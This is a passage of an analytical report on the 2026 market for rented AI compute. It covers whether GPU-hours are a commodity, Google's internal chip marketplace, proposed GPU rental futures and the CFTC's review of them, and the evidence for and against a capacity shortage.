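Finer pricing could make computing either more or less like a commodity. Electricity companies charge by the kilowatt-hour, whatever the power is used for. If GPU clouds all charged for the same few measured resources, buyers could compare them more easily. For now, the variety of units makes comparison harder, since a buyer can't tell whether $3 an hour is cheaper than a given price per token without knowing how many tokens the GPU will produce in an hour.

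### Switching and reselling

Renters can resell GPU time, at least informally. In 2024 they did it to recover money they had already spent. In 2026, when GPUs were scarce, SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. It compared this to renting out an apartment during the Monaco Grand Prix.

Switching to another provider can be much harder, mainly because of data. The research team in the cost model would need about 23 days to move its 25 petabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, and some clouds charge for moving data out. Nanos and colleagues assume that a new cluster at a hyperscaler also needs a month of paid testing and tuning before it can run a large training job properly. That month adds about 3% to the cost of a three-year contract and a third to the cost of a three-month one.

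In the spring of 2026, a dissatisfied customer might also have been unable to switch providers, because buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

The four premises together best fit customers who rent one or a few servers with Nvidia chips for a short time. These customers can switch providers easily, and marketplaces already let them compare sellers. Even so, prices for the same chip can differ several times over. In the cost model, answering queries at a hyperscaler costs 59% more than at a gold neocloud, mostly because the hyperscaler charges more for the GPUs. Its customers may accept this for the convenience of renting GPUs where their data and other software already are, which would mean that its GPU-hours are not fully interchangeable with a neocloud's.

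Large contracts fit the commodity description much less well, because the lab helps design the cluster, negotiates the price privately and can't easily leave. Activant's description of neoclouds as commodity sellers is therefore fair for single servers, but Intrator's objection is reasonable for CoreWeave because the company earned nearly all of its 2025 revenue from committed contracts.

### A market inside Google

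The market that comes closest to treating accelerators as a commodity has only one owner. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026), in *Quota Marketplace*, describe how Google divides several hundred thousand accelerators among its own teams, mainly for training. Managers used to assign chips every three or six months. Now they give teams an income of credits, and software bids for chips on each team's behalf. A separate market for each type of chip clears about once a minute. Leaving aside chips that a business unit already owns, each team receives:

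chips = the smaller of (chips wanted) and (credits bid ÷ price)

Suppose 100 chips are available. Team A wants 60 and bids 60 credits, team B wants 60 and bids 30, and team C wants 40 and bids 10. At a price of 1 credit per chip, they receive 60, 30 and 10 chips, which uses up the supply. If Google then takes back 20 chips to serve a surge of users, the price rises to 1.25 credits and the teams receive 48, 24 and 8 chips, without a manager having to decide whose chips to take.

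Sivan and colleagues compared two similarly large pools of the same type of chip. On average, jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the marketplace and 75% in the pool under the older system. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment and most of the researchers work at Google, but the difference is large.

Prices in the marketplace also suggest that different chips can replace one another. One new type was very cheap at first because teams had to adapt their software to it. They did so without orders from management, and its price rose almost to that of a comparable older type. This is stronger evidence for the commodity claim than anything in the public market, where few customers can choose so freely between chips.

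Even at Google, chip-hours aren't perfectly interchangeable. In about 10% of cases, a team wins enough chips but the location where its job must run is too crowded. In about 1%, enough chips are free but not in the right arrangement. A 64-chip job, for example, may need a connected 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Jobs must also tolerate interruptions, since a team can lose its chips when prices rise.

Inside Google, chip-hours behave much like a commodity, though teams can't take their credits to another supplier. The teams share one scheduling system and one owner, so they don't have to worry that their next set of chips will come with insecure networking or slow repairs. Public clouds sell many of the same kinds of chip without that common system, which suggests that the main obstacle to a wider commodity market is differences in the systems and services that come with the chips.

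### Electricity and bandwidth

Electricity shows that a good can be a commodity even if it is hard to store and its price is volatile. An hour of unused power-plant capacity is lost, much like an unsold GPU-hour, and without large stocks to draw on, prices can swing sharply. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the wholesale price reached its legal limit of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times its usual level.

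Electricity from one power plant can replace electricity from another. Grid operators make these swaps throughout the day, and customers don't notice because every plant has to supply the same voltage and frequency. When a plant fails, the operator calls on reserves that customers have already jointly paid for. GPU customers have no such operator. If a neocloud's cluster fails, its customer's job stops, even if another company has idle GPUs.

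Location matters for both electricity and GPU capacity. A congested power line can't carry more electricity, so markets such as PJM set separate prices for different places. A GPU can serve users across the continent, but it can't easily join a training job in another state. Computing has the advantage that many jobs can wait, whereas uses of electricity such as lighting usually can't. Google's teams, for example, can set a maximum price and run their work later.

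The market for network bandwidth is a discouraging precedent for trading GPU capacity. In December 1999, the energy company Enron announced the first trade in a standard bandwidth contract, for capacity between New York and Los Angeles. It hoped to repeat its success in trading natural gas and built connection points where buyers could switch between networks. But the telephone companies that owned much of the fibre had little interest in making their product interchangeable with their rivals', and much of the trading was among energy companies. New fibre then flooded the market and prices collapsed. Trading largely disappeared after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

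Bandwidth didn't become a widely traded commodity, even though it had a standard unit, willing traders and abundant supply. Like bandwidth sellers, GPU clouds have a reason to resist commoditisation, since CoreWeave and Nebius earn premiums by offering services that differ from their competitors'. The GPU market has one advantage over bandwidth because its resellers and marketplaces already serve customers who want to use the computing.

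### Would a commodity mean thin margins?

Investors care whether GPU capacity is a commodity mostly because they expect sellers of commodities to earn little. If customers see no difference between sellers, they leave any seller who charges more than the going rate. New sellers keep entering while the price is above cost, and their supply pushes the price down. Eventually the price roughly equals the cost of the most expensive supplier the market still needs, including a normal return on the money invested.

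This takes time, and sellers can earn a great deal in the meantime. Cheah estimated that in 2023 an H100 rented at $4.70 an hour or more paid for itself in under 18 months. High profits drew in new providers, and by early 2024 rents had fallen to about $2.85. In 2026, shortages of memory and power made it harder for new sellers to enter. The rise in the one-year price to March 2026 quadrupled the profit on the H100 in the earlier worked example, although H100s had become no less interchangeable.

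Low-cost sellers can also stay profitable after the price settles. Saudi Arabia earns large profits on oil because its wells are cheap to run and the market also needs oil from expensive wells. A neocloud with cheap credit has a similar advantage. If a rival with more expensive loans sets the price, the neocloud keeps what it saves on interest.

Being different does not guarantee a neocloud a good margin either. Even one with loyal customers can earn little if its suppliers have more power over prices than it does. CoreWeave has held ClusterMAX's top rating in both of the latest editions and charges more than most rivals, but it made a net loss in the third quarter of 2026. Its suppliers and lenders take much of what customers pay. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers used the shortage of 2023 and 2024 to raise their profit margins sharply.

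## Futures contracts on GPU rental prices

A futures contract is an agreement, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. A wheat farmer can sell futures in spring to fix the price of the autumn harvest, and a miller can buy them to fix the cost of grain. Several exchanges have designed similar contracts for GPU rental prices, but the US regulator had not approved the best-known ones by late October 2026.

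Most of these contracts would settle in cash, so nobody would deliver any computing. When such a contract ends, the exchange compares the agreed price with a published index, and one side pays the other the difference. If the agreed price was $2.35 per GPU-hour and the index ends at $2.82, the buyer receives 47 cents for each hour in the contract. Exchanges normally collect losses every day rather than at the end, and they require a deposit from both sides.

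### The planned contracts

CME Group, the American exchange company that lists crude oil and corn futures, announced on 11 August 2026 that it would launch two GPU futures contracts on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. According to *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026), one would track an index of H100 rental prices from the data firm Silicon Data, and the other would track the firm's B200 index. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for an average month. At $2.35 an hour, a contract would be worth about $1,716, small enough for a startup with a few dozen GPUs.

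When CME and Silicon Data announced the plan in May, they intended to convert time on other chips into H100-hours at preset rates, according to Li and colleagues. The final design gives each chip its own contract, so traders don't have to agree on how many H100s a B200 is worth.

CME's rivals would use different indices. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, made a deal with Ornn in May, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. On 3 September, Nodal Exchange announced cash-settled contracts on an index that covers Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and comes from another data firm, Compute Desk. Architect Financial Technologies also plans to use that index, according to Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*.

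The choice of index could greatly affect a contract's payout. Two H100 indices differed by 66 cents in September 2026, and a gap of that size would change the payout on 1,000 contracts by $481,800.

Brett Harrison, who runs Architect, told Transformer that GPU futures would become "a multiple-trillion-dollar market". Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026) estimates that the AI chips installed at the end of 2025 provide computing worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. The lower figure is plausible, since 20 million H100 equivalents would earn about that much at $2.45 an hour each. But companies use many of those chips themselves or rent them under private contracts, so index providers can observe prices for much less of that computing.

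An earlier attempt to trade computing failed. In 2014, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse helped launch a market for spare cloud capacity, and the market's founders hoped that futures would follow. The market closed in 2016 because ordinary processors were too hard to standardise and different clouds were too expensive to connect, according to The Economist (2026). Cash settlement avoids the cost of connecting clouds, but someone still has to decide which rentals are similar enough to count towards one price.

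### A worked hedge

Suppose a firm will rent 1,000 H100s for one month next spring. Its supplier charges $2.35 per GPU-hour today but will set the final price when the month begins. At today's price, the bill would be 1,000 GPUs × 730 hours × $2.35 = $1,715,500. To protect itself against a price rise, the firm buys 1,000 futures contracts at $2.35.

By spring the index has risen 20%, to $2.82, and the futures have gained $343,100. The supplier, however, raises its price by 30%, which adds $514,650 to the bill. The gain would have covered a 20% increase exactly, but it leaves $171,550 of this one uncovered. The firm therefore pays 10% more than it planned, compared with 30% more if it had not hedged.

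Basis risk is the risk that the index and the hedger's own price move differently. It can also make a hedge worse than no hedge, as the last row shows:

| Index | Supplier's price | Change in rental bill | Result on futures | Net extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | Up 20% | +$343,100 | +$343,100 | $0 |
| Up 20% | Up 30% | +$514,650 | +$343,100 | $171,550 |
| Down 20% | Unchanged | $0 | −$343,100 | $343,100 |

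If the supplier's price always moved one and a half times as much as the index, the firm could buy 1,500 contracts and cover the whole increase. Real prices are less predictable. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, gives the standard formula for the number of contracts to buy per unit of exposure:

h* = ρ × σS ÷ σF

Here σS is the standard deviation of changes in the firm's own price, σF is the standard deviation of changes in the futures price, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of changes. If the supplier's price is 1.5 times as volatile as the futures price and the correlation is 0.85, the firm should buy 0.85 × 1.5 × 1,000 = 1,275 contracts.

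That hedge removes ρ², or 72%, of the variance in the firm's costs. It reduces the standard deviation by only 47%, which is a better guide to the change in the size of a typical surprise because standard deviation is measured in dollars rather than squared dollars.

The correlation could easily be lower than 0.85. SemiAnalysis' composite H100 index barely moved during the shortage of early 2026, so futures on it would have given a renter no protection from the rise in contract prices. The exchanges plan to use other indices, but Transformer points out that Compute Desk's index relies on prices from independent neoclouds and misses the private deals of the largest AI companies. Harrison replies that a partial hedge is still valuable, which is a fair answer for a startup that rents from neoclouds but less so for a lab that negotiates its own five-year contracts.

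Neoclouds would mostly sell futures, to protect themselves from a fall in rents. Harrison argues that this could lower their borrowing costs, because lenders would have a market price for valuing future revenue. But a neocloud with a take-or-pay contract already has a fixed price until the contract ends, so it most needs protection in the years after that, when it may still owe money on the chips. Traders may not offer prices so far ahead. Silicon Data's forward price estimates extend only to 36 months, according to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*.

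Selling futures could also leave a neocloud short of cash. If it sold 10,000 contracts at $2.35 and the futures price rose 20%, it would have to pay the exchange $3.4 million, possibly months before it could rent out its GPUs at the higher price.

If a neocloud goes bankrupt, its customer's futures still pay according to the index, but the customer has to find other GPUs. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) therefore treats reserved capacity partly as a loan to a seller that may default.

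### Why the usual pricing formula fails

For a good that traders can store, the futures price depends closely on today's price:

futures price ≈ today's price + interest + storage costs

Suppose gold costs $4,000 an ounce, and interest and storage for a year come to $220. If one-year futures traded at $4,500, a trader could borrow money, buy gold, store it and sell futures, for a safe profit of $280 an ounce. Traders would keep doing this until the futures price fell to about $4,220. If it fell much further, owners of gold could profit by selling their metal, earning interest on the money and buying the gold back through futures.

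GPU time can't be stored. An H100 that sits idle for an hour in March can't do two hours of work in one hour in June. If the rent is $2.35 an hour today, a June futures price of $1.70 or $3.20 could be reasonable, depending on how much new capacity and demand traders expect. 杨 cites a recent study of AI computing prices, which concludes that the usual formula for calculating a futures price from today's price doesn't apply to GPU time. The study is very probably Bandi's, which the US regulator also cites.

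Electricity, like GPU time, is hard to store, yet it has had successful futures markets for decades. The difficulty of storage does make futures prices harder to interpret. Xing draws on a 2002 model of electricity markets by Bessembinder and Lemmon, in which the futures price can differ from the expected price because buyers and sellers want to avoid risk. For example, traders might expect an H100 to rent for $2.00 next June, while renters who fear another shortage pay $2.20 to lock in a price. The futures price would then be 10% too high as a forecast.

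Some limits on the futures price remain, because term contracts and GPUs last longer than an hour. A trader could rent an H100 for a year at a fixed price, sublet it month by month and sell twelve monthly futures to lock in the income. This would be profitable if the futures prices averaged well above the one-year price, so the two should stay roughly in line. The link is looser than for gold, because the trader needs a spare GPU and a series of subtenants. A spare GPU would have been hard to find in early 2026, when many providers had sold out.

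### Short chip generations and concentrated supply

Xing lists several obstacles to futures on GPUs themselves, rather than on GPU time. A new generation arrives every 18 to 24 months, so the chip in a 12-month contract might be outdated at delivery. GPUs also differ in too many ways to fit a simple standard. Nvidia has over 80% of the market for high-end AI chips, so prices depend heavily on its decisions.

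Xing considers futures on GPU time more feasible, and the obstacles are smaller. The H100 still rents well about four years after its release, so a one-year contract on its hours is unlikely to become worthless. But exchanges will need new contracts for new chips, and a firm with older GPUs may find that most traders have moved to the newer contracts. A contract for one type of chip also doesn't account for differences in networking, storage and reliability. According to Transformer, Silicon Data found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by as much as 38%, so a firm's cost per completed job can still vary when its hourly price is fixed.

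The supply of rented GPUs is less concentrated than the supply of new ones, but Nvidia could lower rental prices at every cloud provider by releasing a better chip early.

Xing mainly proposes futures on tokens rather than GPU time. A customer who buys tokens doesn't care which GPU made them, so token futures avoid some of the problems of comparing hardware. In Xing's simulations, they reduced the volatility of a company's costs by 62% to 78%, but these results depend on assumptions about how token prices behave.

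Ageing would probably be a worse problem for contracts on tokens than for contracts on chips. Xing's standard token comes from a model at least as good as GPT-4 Turbo was in January 2024. By Xing's figures, the price of tokens at about that level fell more than 40-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, much faster than H100 rents. A contract tied to an old quality standard could soon be a poor guide to what companies pay for the models they use.

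### The regulator's review

An American exchange can list a new contract by certifying that the contract complies with the law or by asking the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for approval. Either way, the contract must not be easy to manipulate. On 19 August 2026, eight days after CME announced its launch date, the CFTC issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*. The agency's preliminary view was that computing may not yet be interchangeable, standardised or liquid enough for a normal commodity futures market.

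The CFTC had little reason to exaggerate these problems, since its chairman, Michael Selig, wants the market to exist. PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) quotes his statement that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute."

Much of the request concerns manipulation by companies that both rent out GPUs and supply prices to an index. A provider that had bought 10,000 contracts would gain $730,000 for every 10 cents it added to the final index price. If the index used advertised prices, the provider could raise the advertised price of GPUs that were already sold out, at no cost. Averaging across many providers would limit the effect, but a small market might not have enough of them.

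Prices from real deals can also be misleading. David Wender of Symmetric Research, a startup that wants to help banks value data centres, told Transformer that a provider could report a high GPU price while secretly giving the customer cheap storage. The customer's total bill would not change, but the index would rise. The CFTC asked whether exchanges should have to share information with every company whose prices enter an index. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority to supervise the technology companies themselves.

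The request for comments did not automatically delay CME's launch (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). But CME did not expect to have approval in time, according to *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell).

*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported on 29 October that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses. Ornn argued that existing law is flexible enough for well-designed contracts and already protects against manipulation (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*).

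The Hyperliquid Policy Center, a group linked to the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, wants the CFTC to allow futures on GPU rental prices and token prices, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). It also supports perpetual futures, which never expire. It accepts that the agency should review them case by case and set standards for price indices, surveillance and risk controls, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*. Ornn and Hyperliquid could both earn money from the new market, so their acceptance of safeguards against manipulation is more informative than their support for the contracts.

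CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained of unequal treatment, asking why its contracts needed a long review when Kalshi, a prediction-market company, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). His complaint is fair if Kalshi's product also depends on a GPU price index, because the same companies could manipulate that index, but this is equally a reason to examine Kalshi's product more closely. The complaint was part of a wider dispute, in which CME had sued the CFTC in June for letting Kalshi list perpetual contracts on bitcoin (Law360, *CME Group Sues CFTC Over Perpetual Contracts Approval*).

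On 23 October, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). EconoTimes says a separate CFTC review of two GPU rental futures was due to run until 9 November. These are probably CME's contracts, since that date is exactly 90 days after CME's August announcement. There appear to be no reports by early December that the CFTC had approved the contracts or that trading had begun.

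### What a listing would show

Approval of a GPU futures contract alone would be weak evidence that GPU capacity is a commodity in the economic sense. A cash-settled contract needs a number that both sides trust, not interchangeable goods. CME, for example, already lists futures on the temperature in various cities. American law also defines "commodity" very broadly, to include almost any service on which futures trade. The CFTC has asked how that definition should apply to computing, according to Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), but its answer would not make one company's cluster a good substitute for another's.

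Heavy trading would be better evidence, depending on who was trading. Speculators can bet on an index that has little connection to what most customers pay. If neoclouds and their customers hedged with the futures for several years, the rental prices they charge and pay would probably be moving closely with the index. That would support the claim that GPU rentals have a common price, at least for the chips and contract lengths in the index.

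If hedgers abandoned GPU futures because the index didn't follow their own prices, that would be good evidence against a common price for GPU time. A failure while rents were stable would be much weaker evidence. CME stopped trading pork belly futures in 2011 after bacon prices became more predictable, though pork bellies were still a commodity. Deutsche Börse's cloud market is a more relevant warning, because it failed partly because of problems with standardisation.

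Futures could also make GPU capacity more like a commodity. Once a trusted index exists, a neocloud and its customer can sign a contract at, for example, the index price plus 10 cents, much as oil companies price contracts against Brent. Lenders might prefer such contracts because these could be easier to hedge.

A contract with physical delivery would be a much stricter test of whether customers treat GPU-hours from different providers as interchangeable. The seller could choose which approved provider supplied the 730 hours, and would pick the cheapest one that met the standard. Customers with real work to run would therefore buy the contract only if they were willing to use any approved provider.

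## Whether capacity is short today

People who call AI computing "underbuilt" may mean any of three things:

- Buyers can't get as much capacity as they want at today's prices.
- Buyers some years from now would pay the full cost of more capacity than companies are building.
- Society would be better off with more capacity, though some opponents of data centres think it would be better off with less.

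Any of these can be true without the others. A town's only hotel may turn guests away during a festival, yet a second hotel might not fill enough rooms over the year to repay its loan. Similarly, a GPU shortage in 2026 wouldn't prove that a data centre due in 2029 will make money.

GPU time can be expensive without being in shortage. Suppose providers have 1,000 GPUs and customers want to rent 1,300 at $2.35 an hour each. Capacity is short by 300. If the price rises to $3.20 and customers then want only 1,000, the shortage is over. There are no more GPUs than before, but anyone willing to pay the going rate can rent one.

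The argument that capacity is short today has four premises:

1. Providers have sold all their capacity.
2. Customers renew contracts for old chips at the same price or a higher one, although newer chips compute more cheaply.
3. Customers want the capacity to use it, not to hoard it.
4. Suppliers can't add much capacity within months.

Capacity is short if providers have nothing left to sell and customers would use more. The renewals help check sellers' claims because they show what customers were willing to pay. A shortage can last because supply is slow to grow.

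### What sellers reported

By March 2026, it was nearly impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time, according to SemiAnalysis. Most providers it asked had no H100s or H200s coming off contract, and buyers had already booked the new clusters due over the following months. In August, CoreWeave still described its near-term capacity as sold out.

Microsoft made similar statements all year. In July, its officials said new capacity was "immediately monetized", and its finance chief, Amy Hood, did not estimate when supply would catch up, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In October, she told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026). The shortage has lasted longer than Microsoft first suggested. In October 2025, Hood said that revenue "could be higher" if Microsoft's cloud had more capacity, and she expected the shortage to last at least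 until the fiscal year ended the following June, CIO Dive reported.

Google's autumn results are weaker evidence of a shortage. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that cloud revenue grew 103% and that Thomas Kurian, Google's cloud chief, spoke of "extraordinary demand" for TPUs. But a company can double its sales while it still has spare capacity. Google has also begun to sell TPU systems for customers' own data centres, so some of its growth doesn't depend on the capacity of its own.

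Nearly all of these sources sell capacity or help others sell it. Customers sign sooner when they believe a provider is sold out, and investors are reassured that the spending isn't wasteful. Executives who mislead investors risk lawsuits, but a remark as vague as "demand exceeds supply" is hard to prove false.

Sellers' behaviour is better evidence. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that CoreWeave raised prices by 20% in the spring and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. A provider with many idle GPUs would have been foolish to make its terms that much worse for customers.

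### What buyers went without

Buyers of computing have less reason to exaggerate a shortage, because talk of a shortage pushes up the prices they pay. In the spring, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". Tunguz says the shortage forced OpenAI to cancel products.

At the start of April, Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that the limits were tighter and that OpenAI was courting Anthropic's frustrated developers.

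Usage limits alone are weak evidence of a shortage. If a subscriber pays $100 a month and uses 50 GPU-hours that cost $2.35 each, the lab loses $17.50 on that customer and has a reason to set a limit even when GPUs are plentiful. Outages can come from software faults rather than a lack of capacity. Anthropic also restricted its newest model that spring to about 40 organisations. Rivals attributed this to a lack of computing capacity, but Anthropic said it was because the model could carry out cyberattacks, which would be reason enough to restrict it even if chips were plentiful.

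The price Anthropic agreed to pay for more capacity is stronger evidence of a shortage. In May, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on computing in all of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the price may have included a large premium. Anthropic was also renting from a direct competitor, and it probably would not have accepted such a deal if other providers had had that much capacity to rent.

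In a memo quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing capacity a "strategic misstep". This is a rival's account, but it is plausible, because labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and Anthropic probably grew faster than it expected.

Anthropic's planning mistake does not rule out a market shortage. If providers had had spare GPUs, the company could have corrected its mistake in a few weeks. Poor planning explains why Anthropic suffered most, but OpenAI had secured more capacity and was also short. Epoch AI considers these two very large buyers the most likely cause of the tight supply.

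### Renewals of old chips

In early 2026, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. Normally a customer would demand a discount on an ageing chip or move to a newer one that does the same work for less. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, while the newest were "setting new highs", according to Gerut.

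Some customers may have had other reasons to stay with H100s. Moving data and testing a new cluster takes time, and SemiAnalysis notes that H100s are the best value for some training jobs. But both reasons applied equally in October 2025, when a one-year contract cost 28% less than it did the following March, so they don't explain the price rise.

Higher memory prices are a better alternative explanation, and they probably account for some of the increase in rents. They made new servers more expensive, which let the owners of old ones charge more. Cheaper memory could therefore bring rents down even if demand stayed the same.

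### Hoarding

SemiAnalysis reports that customers who held on-demand GPUs in early 2026 refused to give them back even after prices rose. They may have been using the GPUs, or afraid that they couldn't get them again, or both.

Companies that fear a shortage of GPUs can cause one by renting more than they need. Suppose ten companies each need 80 GPUs in a normal week and 100 in a busy one, and only one company is busy at a time. Together they need 820, so a supply of 900 is enough. If a rumour that GPUs are running out leads every company to keep 100 at all times, they will want 1,000. Capacity is then short by 100, even though the companies are doing no more computing than before.

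The cost of idle chips limits hoarding. An idle H100 at $2.35 an hour costs about $1,700 a month, so 20 of them cost about $34,000. A tenant can avoid the loss by subletting, as some did in early 2026, which puts the chips back in use. A well-funded startup might still be willing to pay $34,000 a month to avoid ever waiting for GPUs.

A company that can't rent GPUs faces a real shortage, even if others are holding more than they need. But a shortage caused partly by hoarding can end suddenly, because tenants release their spare GPUs once they trust that they can rent more. New construction planned to meet the inflated demand would then be too large. Providers can also buy too much. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds rushing to buy hardware before its price rose further.

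### The same demand counted twice

A startup that needs 64 GPUs may ask five neoclouds for a quote. Each counts the request as demand, so their combined count is 320 GPUs. When capacity is scarce, buyers ask more sellers, so apparent demand grows faster than real demand.

Large contracts can also be counted more than once when a hyperscaler rents capacity from a neocloud and resells it to a lab. If the lab signs a $10 billion contract with the hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler signs a $9 billion contract with the neocloud, the two sellers together report $19 billion of contracts for the same chips.

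This is a good reason to distrust totals of enquiries and contracts. It casts less doubt on the claim that providers sold out, because a provider can't normally rent the same GPU to two customers at once. It also doesn't explain the higher prices in completed deals, except where sellers mistook duplicate enquiries for extra demand and charged more.

### Low utilisation

"Utilisation" can mean several different quantities, which complicates some sceptics' argument that chips can't be short if customers leave so much of their power unused. Suppose customers rent every GPU in a cluster, run jobs on them 75% of the time and get 40% of the chips' peak speed while a job is running. An analyst could truthfully report utilisation of 100%, 75%, 40% or, multiplying the three, 30%.

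If a chip reaches only 40% of its peak speed, another customer usually couldn't use the other 60%, because a job wouldn't fit into the moments when the chip is waiting for data.

The quarter of the time that chips sit idle is a more serious objection to the claim that capacity is short. Google's internal marketplace kept about 24% more of its chips occupied than the older system did. If companies that rent from neoclouds leave their GPUs idle as often as Google's teams did under the older system, better sharing could relieve much of the shortage without new chips. But someone looking for GPUs can't rent another company's idle hours unless that company offers them, so capacity can still be short.

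### Chips that aren't running yet

According to Epoch AI's figures, at least a fifth of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running, which may seem inconsistent with a shortage.

But customers need working computers, and a fast-growing industry will always have many chips in transit. If more chips were waiting than normal installation times can explain, buildings or power were late, and buying more chips wouldn't help. Late buildings did affect Microsoft. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was lower than analysts had predicted, and Hood attributed this to delays in capacity that Microsoft expected from other companies, according to Herrera.

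Installing the chips that companies have already bought could shorten the shortage, because those chips can be running within a few months, while new factories and power lines take years. Prices can also move existing capacity to whoever values it most. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 gave it a large site without new construction, though SpaceX's own lab lost the use of it.

Suppliers therefore can't end a shortage within weeks, but they can change the market a great deal within a year. At the latest annual growth rate of 2.6 times, the world's stock would have roughly doubled between March and early December 2026. H100 rents were higher in early December than in March, so demand probably grew at least as fast. This is good evidence for 2026, but it gives little support to Bank of America's projection, cited by Tunguz, that demand will exceed supply through 2029.

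### Why backlog is weak evidence

Backlog, the revenue a seller expects from signed contracts, can grow without anyone wanting more GPUs today, because it counts payments promised over many years. Sellers often cite it as a sign of shortage. CoreWeave's backlog grew by more than a quarter between June and September 2026.

A backlog can grow because contracts get longer, even if customers rent no more GPUs. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour adds $20.6 million to the backlog with a one-year contract and $61.8 million with a three-year one. CoreWeave lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three and raised prices by 20%. The longer minimum alone would have tripled the backlog from its shortest contracts if customers had wanted the same number of chips. With the price rise, that backlog would have been 3.6 times as large as before.

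Construction delays have a similar effect. If a data centre opens six months late, the revenue the provider would have earned in that time stays in the backlog.

Backlog also depends on very few customers. According to Gerut, CoreWeave told analysts on 11 August that it had added about $25 billion of commitments since the end of June. That is most of what it signed in the whole quarter, which suggests a few very large deals rather than steady demand from many buyers.

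Hundreds of billions of dollars in cloud spending can depend on one company's plans. Anthropic's stock market prospectus lists at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and the company owes much of that whether or not it uses the computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Four suppliers (Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft) account for at least $389.9 billion. Microsoft's part is at least $44.9 billion from November 2026 to May 2033, an average of about $7 billion a year.

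Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 2% of what it has committed to spend. The cloud companies' backlog therefore reflects Anthropic's forecast of what its customers will want rather than their orders. The forecast may be right, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone is short of GPUs now.

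### Signs of slack in November

By the end of November 2026, some evidence suggested that capacity was not short. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" that appeared within weeks. Brokers also said that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. This would be expected if some of the earlier demand had been hoarding, and it resembles the resale that ended the first GPU shortage in 2024.

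Among the largest companies, Anthropic had handed back chips and SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh expects new curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free up more capacity.

Unsold servers and falling GPU rents together suggest weaker demand, or at least demand that no longer exceeded supply. Unsold servers alone could mean that buyers had no data centre with enough power to run them, but a power shortage would tend to raise the rent of GPUs that were already running.

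Rents for some GPUs were rising. In the week to 28 November, the implied price of a B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, but the B200's rose 4.7% and prices for the H100 and H200 also increased, according to EconoTimes. SpaceX's new price, if it is also per GPU-hour, is about the same as the B300's, so the company may just have been charging too much before.

Anthropic's returned chips are also hard to interpret. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter and that the company struggled relative to OpenAI. If customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic would need fewer chips and OpenAI more, with little change in the total. Anthropic may also have been replacing expensive emergency capacity with cheaper chips from its long-term suppliers. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's growth to recover and thinks it will need more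 computing than it has committed to buy.

Capacity was very probably short from February 2026 until at least late summer. Buyers went without capacity they wanted, and both prices and renewals moved as they would in a shortage. The evidence for a shortage in early December is much weaker. Hood's statement in late October suggests that Microsoft was still short of capacity, but about 30% of H100 listings were marked as available at the start of November, at posted prices well above those of the spring. Many smaller customers could probably get GPUs by then, but only at high prices.

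### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is the share of rentable GPUs that have a paying customer, across the market and for each type of chip. GPU providers rarely publish anything similar.

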